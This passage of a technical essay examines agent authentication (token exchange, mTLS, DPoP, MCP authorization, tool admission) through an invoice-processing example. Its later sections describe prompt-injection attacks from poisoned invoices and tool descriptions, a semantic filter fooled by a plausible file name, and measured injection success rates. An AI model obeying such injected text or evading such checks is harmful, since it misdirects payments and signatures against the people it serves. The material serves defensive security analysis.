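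The agent service contains no code for the exchange, so developers can add another service behind the same proxy without writing exchange code for it. The policy allows an agent to do only what both it and the user are permitted to do. For example, `summarizer-tech` and Alice may both read finance and engineering documents, so the agent can read them for her. An agent restricted to human-resources documents could read nothing on her behalf.

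The demonstration's token has the agent, `summarizer-tech`, in the `sub` field and Alice in `act`, which is the reverse of what RFC 8693 specifies. The demonstration still works because its document service expects this order. But a ledger that follows the standard would record that Alice was acting for the agent, and might look up permissions as if the agent were a user.

The certificates also identify services, not individual agents. The connection shows the document service that the agent service is calling, but the name `summarizer-tech` appears only in the token. Kagenti can give agents their own SPIFFE identities where the deployment allows it.

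The document service verifies the token and the certificate independently, so a thief who has a stolen JWT but no certificate can't get in. Red Hat concludes that "a stolen JWT can't bypass mTLS," but an intruder who controls the user service has a certificate and could present it with a token stolen from the agent service, and both would pass their checks. The document service can prevent this by accepting document requests only from the agent service's SPIFFE ID, or by requiring a token tied to a certificate.

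Kagenti's tokens also don't work at outside services such as GitHub or Slack, which have their own credentials. Red Hat calls this the "last mile" problem and plans to address it with a separate credential gateway.

### Tokens tied to a certificate or a key

Red Hat's demonstration uses RFC 8705 to let services log in to Keycloak with their certificates. The same standard also defines certificate-bound tokens, which work as follows:

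1. The agent connects to the authorization server over mutual TLS and requests a token.
2. The server puts a SHA-256 digest of the agent's certificate in the token.
3. The agent presents the token to the gateway over mutual TLS.
4. The gateway computes the digest of the certificate on that connection and compares it with the one in the token.

A thief who copies the token but not the private key fails the handshake, and a thief with a different certificate fails step 4. But if the 50 agents on a machine share a certificate, they can use one another's tokens.

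The digest covers the whole certificate, so a token stops working when the agent renews its certificate, even if the token hasn't expired. An agent that renews every 30 minutes needs new tokens just as often. The token also fails if the gateway passes it on to the ledger, because the ledger compares the digest with the gateway's certificate.

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) binds the token to a key without using TLS. The agent creates a key pair, and the authorization server puts a hash of the public key in the token. With each request, the agent sends a signed proof that contains the HTTP method, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The proof doesn't cover the request body, so the recipient can't use it to detect changes there, such as an altered amount.

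DPoP suits services behind a load balancer that terminates TLS, and its key doesn't have to change when the agent's certificate does. A server can also require a nonce in each proof to limit replay. EPOP, a rival IETF draft from May 2026, objects that the nonce requires an extra round trip and makes the server keep state for each client. It also notes that DPoP is unsuitable for message systems such as Kafka because it depends on HTTP addresses and methods.

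DPoP doesn't let the invoice company's gateway forward the agent's token to the ledger either, because the agent signs the gateway's address and the ledger has a different one. This matters little if the gateway exchanges the token for a new one anyway. The agent's token then needs protection only between the agent and the gateway, and the new token only between the gateway and the ledger. Certificate-bound tokens provide this protection well here because both connections already use mutual TLS.

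### What MCP requires

Under the current MCP specification, authorization is optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends OAuth 2.1 for servers that communicate over HTTP. When an agent and a networked tool server use it,

- the agent tells the authorization server which tool server it wants a token for;
- the agent sends the token in a header with every request, and never in the web address;
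- the tool server accepts only tokens issued for it, and answers an invalid or expired one with the error code 401;
- the tool server answers a valid token with too narrow a scope with the code 403, after which the agent can request a broader one.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the agent's token to another service. A gateway that appears to the agent as an MCP server must therefore get a separate token for the ledger, for example by token exchange.

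Neither document mentions client certificates or mutual TLS. The specification calls for authorization servers to use HTTPS and issue short-lived tokens, but the company decides whether the agent must also present a certificate. Adding that requirement shouldn't interfere with MCP, because a remote server is now "no different from any other HTTP workload", according to the August roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026).

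The MCP specification affects the choice of token because it requires the agent to send its token in a `Bearer` header. Certificate-bound tokens also use this header type, so the gateway can add the certificate check without changing the message format. DPoP uses its own header type, and MCP's maintainers have not yet finalised how to support it.

MCP's usual authorization procedure also has a person approve access in a browser, which doesn't suit an invoice agent that starts at night. The company can let such an agent request a token in its own name, using its certificate to log in. For employees who use MCP through a company account, Model Context Protocol describes an existing extension that spares them from authorizing each server separately and lets administrators control which servers are available. The August roadmap includes further work on token exchange and on recognizing agents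 by their workload identities.

### Tool servers that run as local processes

These methods don't apply to a tool server that runs on the agent's own machine and communicates over standard input and output. In Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the agent starts the server as a subprocess, writes requests to its input and reads results from its output, one JSON message per line. This channel has no TLS handshake, so the agent can identify the server only because it started that program.

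The channel has no headers, so an agent can't attach an OAuth token in the usual way. The specification recommends that the server take any credentials it needs elsewhere from the environment in which it starts.

The lack of a separate identity becomes a problem when the local server makes its own calls. Suppose the invoice agent starts a downloaded mail tool inside its container. Like a shell command run there, the tool can obtain the agent's certificate and private key from SPIRE. It can then connect to the gateway as the agent and try to book invoices. The handshake and the gateway's name check both succeed.

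The company can avoid this by running the mail tool as a networked server in its own container, with its own SPIRE registration entry. The tool then receives the name `/tool/mail`, and the gateway can refuse any booking from it. If a tool has to stay local, the company should treat it as part of the agent and review its code just as carefully.

MCP's maintainers plan to let local servers exchange HTTP messages over standard input and output. An agent could then send a token in a header, but the change would not give the server its own certificate.

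## What authentication does not prevent

The gateway uses the mail server's certificate to verify which server it has reached. The certificate doesn't determine whether agents may use that server, what data they may send it, or which of its tools they may call. An MCP server provides the list of its own tools, and an agent program typically passes the whole list to the model. If the mail server gains a tool called `delete_all_messages` overnight, its certificate stays valid and the invoice agents can call the new tool the next morning.

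### Deciding which servers and tools agents may use

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a way to make these decisions before the first call. Metere's company, Enclawed, wanted its agent to use Google's MCP servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool Google offers. The design adds a signed document on the server and two checks on the agent's side, without changing MCP.

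The document states how sensitive the data is that the server may handle. For the invoice company's mail server, it could contain:

```
id               mail.example.internal
publisher        Example Company
version          2.3.1
clearance        confidential
capabilities     mcp-server
netAllowedHosts  mail.example.internal
signerKeyId      example-2026
signature        (over all the fields above)
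```

The clearance is one of a ranked set of levels, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. An administrator signs the document offline, and the server publishes it at a fixed web address. The agent's side has its own list of accepted signing keys, which Metere calls the trust root. This list is separate from the TLS trust store, and it specifies which levels each key's owner may vouch for. In the strict version, the software locks the list right after startup, so a misled agent can't add a key later.

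The software then makes eight checks and refuses the server at the first failure:

1. The document is well formed and describes an MCP server.
2. It names a signing key and carries a signature.
3. The key is in the trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The trust root allows this key to vouch for this clearance.
6. The signature is valid.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the data requires.
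8. The server's address is on the document's list of hosts, if there is one.

The fifth check prevents a team with authority over internal servers from approving a server for restricted data. The eighth stops an attacker from copying a genuine document to a different server.

Even after a server is admitted, agents can call only the tools that an administrator has listed for it. The software checks the tool name in every call against that list before sending anything, so a call to an unlisted tool such as `delete_all_messages` fails even if the server advertises it. Enclawed also has a permissive version that only warns when a server fails the eight checks, so the invoice company would need the strict version.

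Metere tested the checks with 31 disguised tool names, such as an approved name followed by a semicolon and a second command. The software rejected all 31 without any network traffic. It also rejected 12 invalid documents and accepted two valid ones. A small language model, Llama 3.2, then attacked each check for 1,500 rounds. The software rejected all 27,025 different tool names and all 14,378 different forged documents that the model generated.

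The large numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because software that accepts only exact names refuses all others by definition, and Llama had no key to sign its forgeries with. The smaller test set was more useful because it exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which did not tie a document to its server's address. None of the tests covered the arguments of a call, and an agent allowed to use `create_draft` can put anything in the draft.

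Google doesn't publish a clearance document either. For Gmail, the case that prompted the design, Enclawed skips the eight checks and relies on a connection description that Enclawed itself signed, so only the list of tools limits the agent.

### When a tool changes after approval

Metere's list contains tool names, so a server can keep the name `search_threads` and change the tool itself. It could add a parameter for personal data, or turn a tool that only read messages into one that deletes them. The server's identity and clearance stay the same, and every check still passes. Metere leaves this problem to a separate monitor, which would record the first definition it receives for each tool and compare later versions with it.

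Ziling Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, instead binds the agent's certificate to its tools. For each tool, the CA takes the name, the version, a hash of the tool and its permissions. It sorts these entries, hashes the whole list, and puts the result in the certificate. At every request, a verifier computes the same hash from the agent's current tools:

H_now = SHA-256(sorted list of current tools)

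The verifier grants access only if H_now equals the hash in the certificate. Adding, removing or changing a tool ends the agent's access until someone approves a new certificate. Sharif's extension, by contrast, lists broad capabilities such as `invoice`, which stay the same when the tool behind them changes.

Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but for closed tools the hash covers only a public descriptor with the name, version and input format. Google could therefore change the code behind a Gmail tool without changing the hash. A company should add the tool's written description to the descriptor, because the model reads that text when it chooses a tool.

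| Event | Metere's list of tools | Zhou's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gains a new tool | Calls to it fail | All access ends until the CA issues a new certificate |
| An approved tool's input format changes | Nothing happens | All access ends |
| An approved tool's code changes | Nothing happens | All access ends if the hash covers the source code |
| A misled agent calls an approved tool | The call succeeds | The call succeeds, and signed records help to trace it |

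Zhou ran the system on five cooperating agents with real model calls. It detected all seven attacks in the test, including an added tool, a replaced tool and a model other than the one named in the certificate. It raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs and added about 10 milliseconds to runs of about a minute. Zhou had designed a check for each of these attacks, so the result shows that the checks work together in a running system, but it gives little evidence of how the system would handle attacks that nobody anticipated.

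The check also needs a reliable list of the agent's current tools. The gateway could supply it, since it passes the tools on to the agents, but an agent program controlled by an intruder could keep reporting the old list. Issuing new certificates adds little work for the invoice company, whose agents already renew theirs every half hour. Most of the work is reviewing each change. Zhou suggests accepting any version in a range, such as every 2.x release of a search tool, which requires fewer reviews but gives less protection.

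### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. When an invoice agent opens a supplier's PDF, the words in the PDF join the company's own instructions in the model's context, and no marking reliably separates the words the model should obey from those it should not. This makes prompt injection possible. For example, hidden text in an invoice can cause the agent to change a supplier's bank account number. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker needs no access to the application, only control over something the model will read. Authenticating the invoice company's servers does not prevent this attack, because the mail server that delivers the invoice and the ledger where the account number is changed are both genuine.

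Security researchers call a program in the agent's position a confused deputy. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy about a compiler that was allowed to write to a system directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file there, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills.

An attacker who misleads an agent can use its key without being able to steal it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes this confused deputy threat, in which "the agent is authorized; the use is not intended", from token theft, in which the attacker replays a credential from somewhere else. TPMs, short credential lifetimes and mutual TLS help prevent theft, but they don't stop a misled agent from misusing its key.

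Models differ widely in how often they follow injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a dangerous action as part of the user's task. Cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of cases on average, and the leading models in 19%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test in which an outside company ran 72 attacks ten times each. Anthropic's latest models at the time followed 0.09% of the attacks without extra safeguards and none with an automated check on each action. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed 19% without safeguards and 5.8% with OpenAI's own check.

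Anthropic commissioned that test, and the attacks had been tuned against one of its older models, which may have affected the comparison between the two companies. If the 0.09% rate held for invoices, sending a poisoned invoice to each of the 10,000 agents would still mislead about nine of them.

#### Checking the values in each call

Because some injections will succeed, the company needs rules that hold whatever the model outputs. Mellafe Zuvic examined LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit, three toolkits for building agents. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are allowed. In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain carried out a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. The call came from a fixed output that stood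 in for a misled model.

Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list of verified accounts. ScopeGate checks the tool's name, the permitted values, a ceiling on the amount and a key that prevents repeated payments, and it refuses anything it can't evaluate. None of 48 prepared attempts to bypass it succeeded, nor did any of 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal. The prepared attempts had earlier exposed a bug that let a "not a number" amount pass the ceiling check.

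The list of verified accounts must not depend on the model's output, even indirectly. If the invoice agent also updated the supplier register from incoming mail, an attacker could send one message to change the register and another to collect the payment.

Such rules still allow some misuse. An attacker could have a genuine supplier overpaid, as long as the payment stays under the ceiling. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes rules that forbid dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. It acknowledges that its system doesn't check the values in a single permitted action, so the company would need both kinds of rule.

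### An experiment with a signing key as a tool

In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, Sambrook and Sovio (2026) measured how much a protected key helps once the agent has been misled. They gave agents an MCP tool that signs files. The tool sends each file to a keystore through PKCS#11, the standard interface to HSMs, and returns the signature. The agent can't read the key, but it can request a signature on any file it can name.

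Sambrook and Sovio put four layers of rules in front of the keystore:

1. Only registered agents can reach it.
2. Each conversation gets its own short-lived session, which stores the user's request before the agent reads anything from outside.
3. Fixed rules limit the tools and the number of signatures, compare the file with a hash that the operator committed beforehand, and flag sessions that have fetched outside content.
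4. A second language model, the semantic filter, judges whether the signature fits the user's request.

The keystore itself is the fifth layer.

#### Two baselines

The agents had three ordinary tasks, such as reading a contract and signing it. Injected text, in a format from the AgentDojo benchmark, instructed them to do one of four other things: sign a leaked budget, sign a poisoned contract, sign an attacker's file before starting the task, or read out the private key. Each of the 12 combinations ran four times on each of three models, for 144 trials per condition. The system prompt instructed every model to follow all instructions, so the outcome would depend on the layers rather than the model's caution.

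Signing the wrong file and stealing the key are different problems, so each had its own baseline. For the three signing attacks, the baseline agent used the same keystore with the rules switched off, which tests whether a protected key is enough by itself. For the theft, the baseline agent had an ordinary file tool and access to a key file.

| Attack | Trials | Successes in the baseline | Successes with all layers | What stopped it |
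|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substitute file | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | The committed hash |
| Sign a file before the task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | The committed hash |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | There was no key file to read |
| Total | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

Storing the key in the keystore prevented the eight thefts but not the other 18 attacks. Only the authorisation rules stopped those.

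The result on the eight thefts is not strictly about hardware, because the trials used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM. The agents failed because their tools could not reach a key file, so a separate signing service with a software key should have stopped them too. A physical device adds protection against an intruder who takes over the machine and reads its memory or disk. Sambrook and Sovio checked that their software also works with a real TPM, but they did not repeat the attacks on it, and they excluded a compromised operating system from the start.

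The 18.1% depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen2.5-72B signed substitute files in 11 of 24 trials and never disclosed the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed one substitute and disclosed the key in 6 of 12. The figure excludes a fourth model, Minimax-M27, because its own resistance to the attacks would have hidden the effect of the layers. Only one of 48 attacks on it succeeded, and including it would have lowered the baseline to 14%. The 0% depends less on the choice of models, since a file with the wrong hash fails the check on any of them. With the layers in place, all 20 harmless tasks that the models attempted succeeded.

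#### The committed hash

Before the agent reads any outside text, the operator computes the SHA-256 hash of the document to be signed and registers it through a function the agent can't call. When the agent later requests a signature, the software compares the submitted document's hash with the registered one. This check takes less than a millisecond and doesn't depend on how an attacker misled the agent.

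Checking a tool against a committed hash also defends against tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains malicious instructions. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor, which kept trusting an MCP configuration by name after its contents changed. In their test, poisoned descriptions misled two models in 17 of 18 trials and a third model in none of nine. With a committed hash, no attack succeeded on any of the three models.

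The operator can only commit to a document that already exists. An agent that has to find and fix a bug produces the text itself, so nobody can hash it in advance. Sambrook and Sovio suggest that a company could similarly commit to an amount and a recipient before its agent reads an invoice. The invoice company often knows both beforehand from the purchase order and the supplier register, but it has nothing to commit to when an invoice has no purchase order.

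#### The semantic filter and a plausible file name

The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, but a poisoned tool description redirected the agent to `appendix_b.txt`. The filter looked effective at first, even without a committed hash: successful attacks fell from 27 of 30 trials to none on each of two models.

Then the researchers renamed the substitute `contract_v2_final_approved.txt`, and the filter blocked none of the 60 attempts. The attack succeeded in 80% and 67% of trials on the two models, about as often as without a filter. The filter also failed when the user's request named no file, because it had nothing to compare.

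The filter receives the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not its contents. Sambrook and Sovio withheld the contents so that a malicious document could not mislead the filter as well. The filter therefore relies mainly on the file name, which the attacker can choose.

#### Waiting for a person

When nobody has committed a hash, a fixed rule holds the request until a person approves it. On poisoned requests of this kind, attacks succeeded in 87% of baseline trials on one model and 100% on another. The rule reduced both rates to zero. The filter did not contribute to this reduction, because it approved every one of these requests.

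No person took part, however. In the attack trials the requests expired, which counted as a refusal, and in the harmless trials the test program approved them automatically. The experiment shows that the software waits for an answer, but it did not test whether a person would give the right one.

The rules also protect only requests that pass through them. If the agent can run shell commands and ordinary tools such as Git or SSH can use the same key, a `git commit` is signed without passing through any of the four layers. Sambrook and Sovio therefore insist on separate keys for people and agents.

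#### Signing times

| | SoftHSM | Physical TPM |
|---|---|---|
| One RSA-2048 signature | About 1 ms | About 341 ms |
| A whole request without the filter | About 10 ms | About 350 ms |
| A whole request with the filter | About 1.07 s | About 1.41 s |
| Average wait with 20 agents, without the filter | 0.17 s | 31 s |
| Failed requests with 20 agents | None | 67 of 100 |

With 20 agents, the TPM kept working but answered so slowly that most of their five-minute sessions expired before it had finished. Its best rate in the load test was 0.47 signatures a second, with five agents. At that rate, the 50 invoice agents on one machine could each sign a booking about every 106 seconds. A company that wants hardware-signed bookings would probably do better to send them to a network HSM.

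The filter is also a bottleneck. It handled less than one request per second no matter how many agents were waiting, because the test machine ran only one copy of the model.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a November 2026 design, extends the same idea from signing files to logging in to services. It uses ideas from passkeys, which let a person log in to a website with a key that the browser will use only for that site.

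The authenticator is a separate program that holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. It keeps a different key for each service and treats the agent and everything it starts as untrusted. The agent can request an action, but the software that runs the agent fills in the destination from the live TLS connection. If a malicious invoice sends the agent to a copy of the ledger at another address, the authenticator has no key for that address, and the real ledger would reject a signature made for that address.

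A person sets the limits in a mandate and signs it with a passkey. The mandate names the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. For the invoice agent, it could allow bookings in the ledger for 30 days and require approval for any change to a bank account. For each such change, the approver's phone shows a summary and the approver's passkey signs that one request, so an attacker can't reuse the approval for another change.

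The mandate also sets a minimum assurance level, so that a service doesn't have to interpret evidence from every kind of hardware:

| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL3 | In a confidential computing environment that also isolates the agent's code |
| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key storage, or with only a cloud workload identity as evidence |
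| AL0 | In ordinary software |

The levels are convenient but coarse. AL2 covers every TPM, including models with the flaws described earlier, so a service that checks only the level can't exclude those models. The service also can't tell from a high level whether someone has misled the agent.

Ganesan has not built a full implementation and reports no measurements. In an informal security analysis of five real incidents, Ganesan estimates that the authenticator would have blocked three and contained two. On a shared machine, the authenticator signs only for programs it launched and their descendants. A shell command that a misled agent starts would seem to qualify, so only the mandate would limit what it can do. Ganesan acknowledges that an intruder with administrator rights can defeat this check.

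### Approval fatigue

Both designs fall back on a person for the hardest cases, and people approve most requests. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent accept 97% of permission requests. Most of these are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

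Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accountant would. The drop over a session is consistent with fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest.

Other people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against taking repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may reflect habit or a need to keep moving. An authenticator that widened a mandate after many approvals would therefore grant a standing permission based on what may only be habit.

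A passkey signature proves that someone with the approver's device confirmed one exact request, which helps an auditor establish who approved a fraudulent payment. It doesn't show that the approver understood the request, so it does not prevent a mistaken approval.

#### Better requests

The information shown in a request affects how people judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A note from a vendor then misleads the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, and neither the file name nor the recipient looks wrong.

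| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Half the requests in the study were attacks, which probably kept the volunteers alert, and 12 requests are too few to tire anyone. Even so, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests under the best conditions.

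Careful reading also takes time. If each of the 10,000 invoice agents asked one question a day and a reviewer spent 33 seconds on each question, the reviews would take about 92 hours a day, which is full-time work for 12 people.

#### Limits set in advance

Mandates are meant to reduce how often an agent asks its user for approval, but people may not use them that way. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, in sessions of about 11 minutes. Some approved actions one by one. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decisions for later.

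The people with rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, compared with 60% among those who reviewed each action individually. When a rule sent such an action to them for approval, they approved it two thirds of the time. Yan did not establish why, and the study recruited extra participants for the group with rules after random assignment had ended. The actions were also fairly mild, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Still, a mandate that mainly lists actions needing approval looks much like a set of "ask" rules.

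The objection applies less to the committed hash, which needs no approval at the time of signing. Sambrook and Sovio's design is strongest in that case. It is weakest for an agent that processes an inbox on its own, because a person must approve every signature. Their prototype doesn't limit how many requests reach that person, so an attacker could send many harmless requests before a harmful one. Ganesan restricts approvals to the actions named in the mandate and leaves it to future studies to determine whether people read the requests.

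Automated review can do part of the work. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it did not get worse over a session. But the filter that accepted `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` was also an automated reviewer, and it failed every time against an attacker who knew what it checked. Automated review is useful alongside fixed rules but a poor replacement for them.

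At the invoice company, the gateway could automatically book an invoice that matches a purchase order and a verified account, and refuse one that exceeds the ceiling. People would then review only the few cases that no rule can decide, mainly new suppliers and changed bank details. For those, the accountant should call the supplier on a number from the company's own records, because everything on the approval screen may come from the same malicious invoice.
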